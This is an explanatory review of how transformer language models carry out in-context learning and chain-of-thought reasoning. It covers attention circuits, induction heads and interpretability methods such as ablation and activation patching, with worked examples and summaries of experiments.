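# Mechanisms of in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning in attention-based models

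## Attention, in-context learning and chain of thought defined

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next at each position. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. In-context learning is their ability to improve at a task by using information in the prompt, without any change to their weights, the numbers learned during training. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and it often makes answers to hard questions more accurate. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers in this field try to work out which components produce in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, and how.

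### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given "The Colosseum is in", it first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers (GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 96), and each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Information stays there for later layers to use unless a layer cancels it by adding its negative.

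Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position to another, followed by a feedforward layer (also called an MLP), which works on every position separately. The feedforward layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feedforward layers often transform it or retrieve facts. Very roughly, attention heads might bring "Colosseum" to the position of "in", and feedforward layers might supply the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome.

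After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means a better prediction. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again on the longer sequence.

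### The attention formula and its two halves

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. At position $i$, an attention head adds the following vector to the residual stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The head multiplies the current vector by $W_Q$ to get a query, and each vector up to and including the current one by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is a score for how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of the head's dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head uses these weights, called the attention pattern, to take a weighted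 average of the value vectors $W_V x_j$, and $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream. The sum stops at the current position $i$ because heads don't read from later positions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines the positions a head reads from. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and writes. They justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. If we record all the attention patterns of a small attention-only model and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the patterns.

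The split causes errors that can be seen in the weights of real models. In a model with a single attention layer, one head may raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit's output depends only on the token the head attends to, so attending to "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors.

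The OV circuit is also harder to study. A plot of an attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it moves. The vector that the OV circuit carries is dense, and its coordinates need not match anything a person could name, which is why *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls it the opaque half of attention.

### In-context learning and its two measures

A model that continues the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" with "late" has picked up from two examples that the task is to give opposites. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this use of a model, called in-context learning, prominent with GPT-3. In their few-shot setting, the prompt holds as many worked examples as fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished case. The model's weights do not change, whereas fine-tuning updates them on a training set for the task.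 On the question-answering test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training, so the term "learning" does not imply the former.

Few-shot accuracy, one of two ways researchers measure in-context learning, is the share of new queries a model answers correctly after seeing a handful of input-output examples. For instance, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contains ten example pairs and a query. A model that correctly completes 80 of 100 prompts about opposites has a few-shot accuracy of 80% on that task.

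Token-loss difference needs no task at all. It compares how well a model predicts late and early tokens of ordinary text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, took the 500th and the 50th token, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary, and averaged over many texts. By the 500th token of a news report on a trial, the names, the subject and the style are all on the page, and prediction gets easier. Suppose the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. The difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. (Olsson and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their score is negative when context helps. Yin and Steinhardt flipped the sign and gave the measure its present name.)

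Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it covers everything a model gains from context and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they noted that it fails to isolate specific behaviours. A model can lower its loss on later tokens just by expecting a surname to come up again, which is little evidence that it can infer a rule from ten pairs. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that switching off certain heads could hurt one measure far more than the other. Much of the later dispute over induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, depends on which measure a study used.

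### Chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one example, a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The prompt first included a worked example about tennis balls that gave only the question and answer, and the model incorrectly replied 27. After Wei and colleagues added the arithmetic before the worked example's answer, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

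This could matter because of the loop that produces text. To answer directly, the model has to do the subtraction and the addition inside its layers before it outputs the number. Doing several steps of inference in the activations, without writing them down, is latent reasoning; Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call it implicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box*. If the model writes "3" first, that token becomes part of the input, and attention heads at later positions can read it like any other.

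Wei and colleagues ran two controls that bear on the definition of chain of thought. In one, they prompted models to write a row of dots as long as the equation needed for the problem, which gives extra tokens to compute over but no content. In the other, they put the reasoning after the answer. On a benchmark of school maths problems, both versions did about as well as answering directly, whereas steps that had content and came before the answer helped.

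Models were writing out intermediate steps shortly before the practice was named chain of thought. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces it to "scratchpads", intermediate computations that Nye and colleagues had models write, mainly for problems about programs. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to elicit the steps without worked examples. In 2022, writing steps improved performance only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Much smaller models now benefit too. A meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks that Pan and colleagues summarise found large improvements mainly in maths and symbolic logic, and small or even negative effects elsewhere.

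A prompt elicits the steps described so far. Since 2024 developers have also trained models specifically to reason at length, with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the early examples. This training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a long trace, a grader checks the final answer, and training adjusts the weights to make traces that led to correct answers more likely. The resulting traces can run to thousands of tokens, with checks, dead ends and fresh starts, and they need no example in the prompt. A prompted chain of thought largely follows the form of its examples, whereas reward shapes these long traces directly. Most mechanistic studies of chain of thought used prompted steps, or small models trained on worked steps, so their results may not apply to these long traces.

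### What the experiments can show

The easiest way to check whether a particular head carries the identity of the landmark in "The Colosseum is in" is to plot its attention pattern. If the head at "in" puts most of its weight on "Colosseum", it reads from the right place, but it could still be moving irrelevant information or information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

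A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the landmark's country, from the model's activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. The model may not use that information, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing. A powerful probe may even learn the task by itself, so careful studies also train one on random labels and check that it does much worse. Attention patterns and probes both yield correlations, which help researchers form a hypothesis about a mechanism, but testing it requires an intervention.

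The simplest intervention is ablation, or switching a component off. If the model can no longer answer "Rome" without the head, the head was necessary for that behaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. The result depends heavily on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, a value that may never have occurred in training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that this typically takes a network out of distribution, so a drop in performance may reflect general disruption. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, which removes only what was particular to this prompt. Removing enough heads of any kind also harms performance, so Yin and Steinhardt compared each ablation with the removal of randomly chosen heads.

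Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the same sentence. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Patching only tests for what differs between the two prompts. These two share a language and a sentence structure, so the experiment doesn't detect components that deal only with those. To find where the model represents the language, one would patch from an Italian version of the sentence instead.

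The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Suppose the Colosseum run is clean and the Louvre run is corrupted. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the answer "Rome". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore that answer. Researchers usually score the result as a fraction. If the logit for "Rome" is 4 above the logit for "Paris" in the clean run and 4 below it in the corrupted run, a patch that raises the difference from −4 to 2 has recovered 6 points out of 8, or 75%.

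Noising and denoising can identify different components, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. A previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but a researcher who ran only denoising would miss the head, because denoising it alone leaves the embedding of "Peace" corrupted.

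Redundancy produces the opposite error, because some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher ablates the main one. Either head is then enough for the behaviour, so neither looks necessary. The compensation is usually partial (Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% from *The Hydra Effect*), so ablating the main head still has an effect, but a smaller one than it would without the backup. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an exact version for an idealised model, with cases of two or more components where patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating any one does not.

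Causal mediation analysis tests whether an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the term as another name for patching, and in this literature it mostly is. In a typical use, Yin and Steinhardt take a head's average output over intact ten-example prompts for a task and insert it into prompts in which they have shuffled the answers among the examples. The more this raises the model's output for the right answer, the more of the task's effect that head can carry by itself.

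Most behaviours depend on several components at once, so researchers also test sets of components, called circuits. To see whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, they replace all activations outside it with activations from a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

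## Induction heads and copying from the prompt

In small transformers without feedforward layers, researchers have traced, down to the weights, a circuit that continues sequences that have already occurred in the prompt. If a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley", the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr" comes up. Elhage and colleagues named the attention head that does this an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, because it follows the rule that whatever followed a token before will probably follow it again. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it can't be a stored table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues then argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning.

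### Two definitions

Some papers define an induction head by its circuit and others by its behaviour. Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour, giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and looking for heads with two properties. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head could often do well by attending to any word that would plausibly come next.

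The circuit definition requires a pair of heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token's identity into the next position. In a later layer, the induction head uses this information to find the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Some papers call the whole pair an induction head, but "induction circuit" is clearer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads 7 4 9 2 7 4 9, where each digit is one token, and has to predict the next digit.

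| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Written by the previous-token head | – | 7 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Match score with the current token, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the previous-token head runs, position 4 holds its own token, 2, and a record that 9 came before it. At position 7, the induction head computes its query from the current token, 9, and its keys from these records. Only the record at position 4 matches. Position 3 contains a 9, but its record is 4, so the head skips the earlier 9 and attends to the token after it. The OV circuit then copies the 2 and raises its logit. For this to work, the induction head must read its keys from the same directions in the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to. Olsson and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters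 the second through its keys.

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. With a match score of 8 and scores of 0 at the other six positions, position 4 gets a weight of $e^8/(e^8+6)$, or about 0.998, and the head copies almost nothing but the 2. With a match score of 2, the weight is $e^2/(e^2+6)$, or about 0.55, so nearly half of what the head copies comes from the wrong positions. Longer prompts need higher match scores, since among 1,000 positions a score of 8 gives the match a weight of only about 0.75.

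Researchers find induction heads in larger models with an induction score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it for a sequence of $N$ tokens that occurs twice in a row:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} A_{N+j-1,\,j}$$

Here $A$ is the head's attention pattern. For the sequence 7 4 9 2 7 4 9 2, the score averages the attention weights from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. A perfect induction head scores 1.

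The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so a head can score highly without copying. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching in an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters and found that two made the correct token less likely.

A head can also meet the behavioural definition without the usual circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a code for each position to the residual stream. In the example, an earlier head at position 7 would attend to the previous 9 and copy its position code, 3. The induction head would then shift the code by one and attend to position 4. Here the earlier head attends to copies of the current token, and its output enters through the induction head's query. A researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would miss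 this circuit.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

Suppose the current token is 9, and an earlier 9 is followed by a 2 at position 4. In a model with a single attention layer, the attention score of position 4 can depend on the 2, the current 9 and their positions. It can't depend on the 9 before the 2, because no earlier layer has copied that information to position 4. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that this limit is real for a version of the task in which the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one.

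The proof turns the task into a communication game. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a position in the list, from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so the message has to carry at least $k$ bits of information.

Suppose Alice's bits are 1 0 1 1 and Bob's number is 2. They interleave their inputs: Bob puts a question mark before Alice's second bit and a 0 before each of the others. Adding a question mark at the end gives `0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?`. The token after the first question mark is 0, the bit Bob needs. A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would therefore let them win the game.

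Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, which splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice can compute her part alone, because both players know that the last token is a question mark. For each head, she only has to send the average of her part and its total weight. With $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, that takes on the order of $hmp$ bits. Since the message must have at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is about half the length of the sequence, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to that length.

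A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. The theorem concerns how $hmp$ must grow with the length, so it does not rule out a large one-layer model on a limited context. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads, a dimension of 768 and a context window of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than the window's length. These models still formed no induction heads, so the theorem alone does not explain their failure.

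### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. The small models had one to six layers, and some used only attention while others also had feedforward layers. The full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning as a difference in token loss and gave six arguments, which vary in type and in the models they cover.

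| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlational | Small and full-scale |
| A change of architecture shifts both | Causal for the architecture, indirect for the heads | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small |
| Some induction heads also handle abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion parameters |
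| The weights explain how the heads work | Mechanistic | Two layers, attention only |
| Large models resemble small ones on these measures | Analogy | Small and full-scale |

Induction heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stays, and the training loss has a bump. One-layer models have neither induction heads nor the rise in token-loss difference.

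After this window, models were much better at completing "The Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the phrase had already occurred. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then. An induction head would cause this error. But Olsson and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the timing, which is that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, enabling other circuits too. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, so the match in timing is less precise for those models.

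To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that one layer could do the job of two. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. A head can now match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough for the jump, but it doesn't show whether larger models also rely on other mechanisms.

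The strongest evidence comes from ablations in small attention-only models, where induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues zeroed each head's output but kept later heads' attention patterns fixed, so the test measured what a head copies, not how it helps other heads determine where to attend. They considered the results only suggestive for small models with feedforward layers, where removing a head can disrupt later computation in complicated ways. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models because of the cost.

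"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" showed that, in the largest model it studied, some heads that met the strict definition on random tokens could also match text less literally. One attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stands for a combination of categories (month or colour, animal or fruit). At the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination. Such a head finds something similar to the current context and copies what followed it. This makes a broader role for induction heads plausible, but a few examples can't establish how much of in-context learning works this way.

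An outside replication in two-layer attention-only models supports the mechanistic argument. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out, and Olsson and colleagues published it. Scherlis replaced the attention pattern of a previous-token head with one that always attends to the preceding token, which recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Matching on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%, so even in these tiny models, matching on a single token is only part of what the head does.

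The remaining argument is that large models go through the same abrupt change as small ones, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after. That similarity is also a reason to doubt the measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The difference ends up at about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although large models are far better at few-shot tasks. The larger model gains its advantage in prediction mostly within the first ten tokens, before the range that the measure compares.

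Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Those ratings seem fair when in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference. The case has become weaker for few-shot accuracy, partly because later ablation studies found a larger role for function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs represent the task.

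Sahin and colleagues tested the link by training two models with 1 billion parameters each on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict from an earlier repetition, which made up 31.7% of the total. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It still learned tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same time as the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the target answer, the two models differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the model with less training in copying did better on 26 of them.

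The abrupt rise in token-loss difference did not occur in that model. The rise also disappeared in the ordinary model when Sahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict. The jump reported in 2022 therefore seems to reflect copying in particular, and other forms of in-context learning can develop without it. Some prefix matching survived the intervention, so the experiment does not rule out a small contribution from induction heads.

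### How the circuit forms in training

The 2022 study showed when induction heads appear but not why they take that long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives an explanation for a simplified model with two attention layers of one head each. The model's input is $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and it must output that item's label. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps the signals separate.

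If vectors of dimension $D$ represent the items and labels, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 for $D = 100$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training from zero keeps these weights in a 19-dimensional subspace. The proof relies on symmetries of the data. Rotating all the items, for example, leaves their distribution unchanged. The average gradient must respect the same symmetries, so each block of the weight matrices is either zero, a multiple of the identity matrix or, where it handles positions, a mix of the identity and one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. Across all the blocks, this leaves 19 coefficients to learn.

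Only three of them grew large in experiments, and together they form an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output that label.

When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster.

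The three numbers grow in the reverse of the order the model uses them. Before training, attention averages over the context. The correct label makes up roughly $1/N$ of that average, so $\gamma$ gets a weak training signal and emerges in time proportional to $N$. To learn $\beta$, the model needs labels that have retrieved their items. The untrained first layer does this only faintly, which weakens the signal by another factor of $N$, so $\beta$ takes time proportional to $N^2$. By then $\alpha$ has a strong signal and follows quickly, and the loss drops. Total training time is therefore proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

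This timing result rests on stronger assumptions than the 19-dimensional one. It assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all input vectors are perpendicular, and that the question is always about the last pair. Natural text is much less regular. For example, words tend to recur in bursts, which Muşat and colleagues suggest helps the circuit form by shortening the effective context. Circuits may also develop differently on tasks that need more than copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer a task from examples and found several phases, each with its own circuit, instead of a single jump.

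### Sequences with several possible continuations

The basic rule is ambiguous when different tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current one. After 7 4 9 2 5 4 9 3 7 4 9, an induction head that matches only the current token, 9, finds two candidates, 2 and 3, and splits its attention between them. Matching two tokens does not help, because "4 9" came before both. The head must also match the 7 before "4 9" to choose 2.

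Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested pretrained models on this kind of problem using sequences built from a few random tokens. They arranged the tokens in several fixed orders and joined these chunks at random. One chunk might be "b c a" and another "c b a", so the token after "c" depends on the chunk. In a harder version, the chunks themselves came in a few fixed orders. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt.

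When Saanum and colleagues ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Induction heads are therefore necessary for this task in the smaller models, even though the basic rule can't solve it.

Induction heads in early layers attended to every successor of the current token, whereas some in later layers attended increasingly to successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. When a text about San Antonio and San Francisco went on to praise the Alamo and ended with "San", a late head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio", while an early head attended about equally to both names.

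The later heads appear to get their information about context from previous-token heads and from heads that attend several tokens back. One layer can copy the previous token's identity forward, and the next can copy it forward again, so a chain of such heads can carry information from further back. When Saanum and colleagues ablated a single previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. Other heads could evidently provide the previous token's identity, so the ablated head was supplying more than that.

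All these sequences consist of repeated tokens. Saanum and colleagues leave open whether the same circuit can find abstract relations from a few examples, where the answer may be a token that is not in the prompt.

### Order in long lists

Bajaj and colleagues borrowed a test from memory research. After recalling one word from a list, people tend to recall a nearby word next, more often a later one than an earlier one. To look for a similar effect in models, the researchers gave them 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. They averaged the predictions over 5,000 orders so that associations between particular words would cancel out.

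An induction head should favour only the word that came right after the repeated one. Most of the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models did this. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 had a clear peak at that word both before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). Mistral favoured repeating the same word before tuning and had the peak only afterwards. None of the models showed the gradual fall-off on both sides that people show.

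Ablating the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced the peak where there was one. In the tuned Qwen model, the probability of the next word in the list was about 0.004 with one head removed and 0.0002 with 100 removed. Ablating random heads usually increased it. This contrast supports a specific role for induction heads, but the probabilities are small. The induction heads were also hard to separate from the rest because most heads in these models had fairly similar scores. Sahin and colleagues, however, found a distinct group in their ordinary model, where 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8.

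Llama 3.1 was the exception, with almost no peak to remove. Induction heads are active in this model on a different task, although its predictions after one repeated word might suggest that it has none.

### In-context changes in representation

In 2025 Park and colleagues placed 16 words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and prompted Llama 3.1 with a random walk over it, in which each word is a neighbour of the last. After about a thousand words, the model put around 90% of its probability on valid next steps. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed the grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this lets it perform the task.

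Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid step, and the model needs no map. Arditi ablated heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to test this. Removing the top four induction heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and removing 32 reduced it to 0.40. Without the top 32 previous-token heads it was about 0.30, while removing 32 random heads left it at 0.85. (Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.2.)

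Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid in the plots, but removing the induction heads did not. Arditi attributes this to previous-token heads mixing each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Over many visits, the average representation of "apple" becomes "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours, which pulls the representations of neighbouring words together. In a toy version, Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. Doing this once was enough to produce the grid.

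Accuracy fell while the grid remained, so the grid is not sufficient for the task. It may be only a by-product of the first half of the induction circuit. The toy version does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, since previous-token heads work from the start. Accuracy also kept rising with more context after Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, so either weaker induction heads or some other mechanism still learned from the walk.

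## How attention layers combine to follow a rule on unfamiliar tokens

Two attention heads compose when the later head reads from the directions of the residual stream that the earlier head wrote to. For example, an induction head reads what a previous-token head wrote. Song, Xu and Zhong argue in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) that composition lets language models follow a rule on input unlike their training data. They trained a small model to copy, then edited and removed heads in pretrained models.

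### Composition between heads

Each attention head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so a head's queries, keys and values each depend on only 64 dimensions of the stream, and its output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. Heads whose subspaces don't overlap have no direct effect on each other.

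Suppose the current token is at position $i$ and an earlier copy of it is at position $j-1$. The previous-token head copies the earlier token into position $j$ by adding $W_{OV}\,x_{j-1}$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the induction head's match score for position $j$ then contains the term

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK} W_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$$

The product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ compares the current token with the token before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, because they connect two layers as if there were a matrix between them. If the product is zero, the induction head can't detect the copied token.

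This is K-composition. In Q-composition, the first head's output enters through the second head's queries, which also affects where the second head attends. In V-composition it enters through the values and affects what the second head moves. Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of each type with the same score:

$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

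$W_1$ is the first head's OV circuit, and $W_2$ is the second head's QK circuit (transposed for Q-composition) or OV circuit. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The score barely rises when two heads share only one direction or a few. For two heads that use each of their 64 dimensions equally, it is about 0.036 if the heads are unrelated, about 0.039 if they share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, and 0.125 if all 64 coincide. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had this problem in GPT-2, where pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score above random pairs. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each with one direction it reads from and one it writes to, and scored the pieces separately.

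The main test case was the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A mover head copies one of the names, and inhibition heads in earlier layers reduce its attention to "John". In each inhibition head, one or two pieces composed with the mover head far more strongly than the rest. Deleting the strongest piece from a single head usually reduced the mover head's preference for "Mary" by 7 to 14%. Moving a head's output along that piece's direction was enough to switch the mover head's attention to the other name. The signal encodes whether to avoid the first or second name rather than the name itself, so it works for any pair of names.

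A small shared subspace also has limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and tested whether it could name the missing one. They could steer the mover head to any item on a short list by varying three inhibition directions together, but at around nine or ten items, the region for each item became small and fragmented. With three objects, setting the signal to the correct item's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86%.

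### Rule learning in a two-layer model

A model that has memorised common patterns can do as well as one that has learned a rule when the test resembles the training data. An out-of-distribution test keeps the rule but changes the statistics that memorised patterns depend on.

Song and colleagues used copying as the rule. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are about $10^{18}$ possible segments of ten tokens, far too many to store. Each training sequence was 64 tokens long. A random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared in it twice, at random positions, and random tokens filled the rest. Token frequencies followed a power law, so a few tokens were very common. The model had two attention layers with one head each and no feedforward layers, and every training step used new sequences.

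For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers made all 64 tokens equally common and lengthened the repeated segment to 25 tokens. They started counting errors a few tokens into the second copy, because the random filler makes a repetition hard to recognise from its first tokens.

Training had two phases. In the weak-learning phase, the model learned the token frequencies and predicted common tokens regardless of the sequence. This reduced its error on sequences like the training data but not on the out-of-distribution test. In the rule-learning phase, which began with a sharp transition near step 2,000, error fell on both kinds of sequence. The final error was lower on the out-of-distribution test, where the longer segment gives the model more to match. A one-layer model stayed in the weak-learning phase for all 20,000 steps, and its predicted probabilities were almost identical to the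 token frequencies. Larger models, including one with eight layers of eight heads, had a transition similar to the two-layer model's.

These results are good evidence that the two-layer model learned to copy in a way that does not depend on the segment's length or on token frequencies. But all 64 tokens occurred in training, so the test used only new sequences of tokens the model had already seen.

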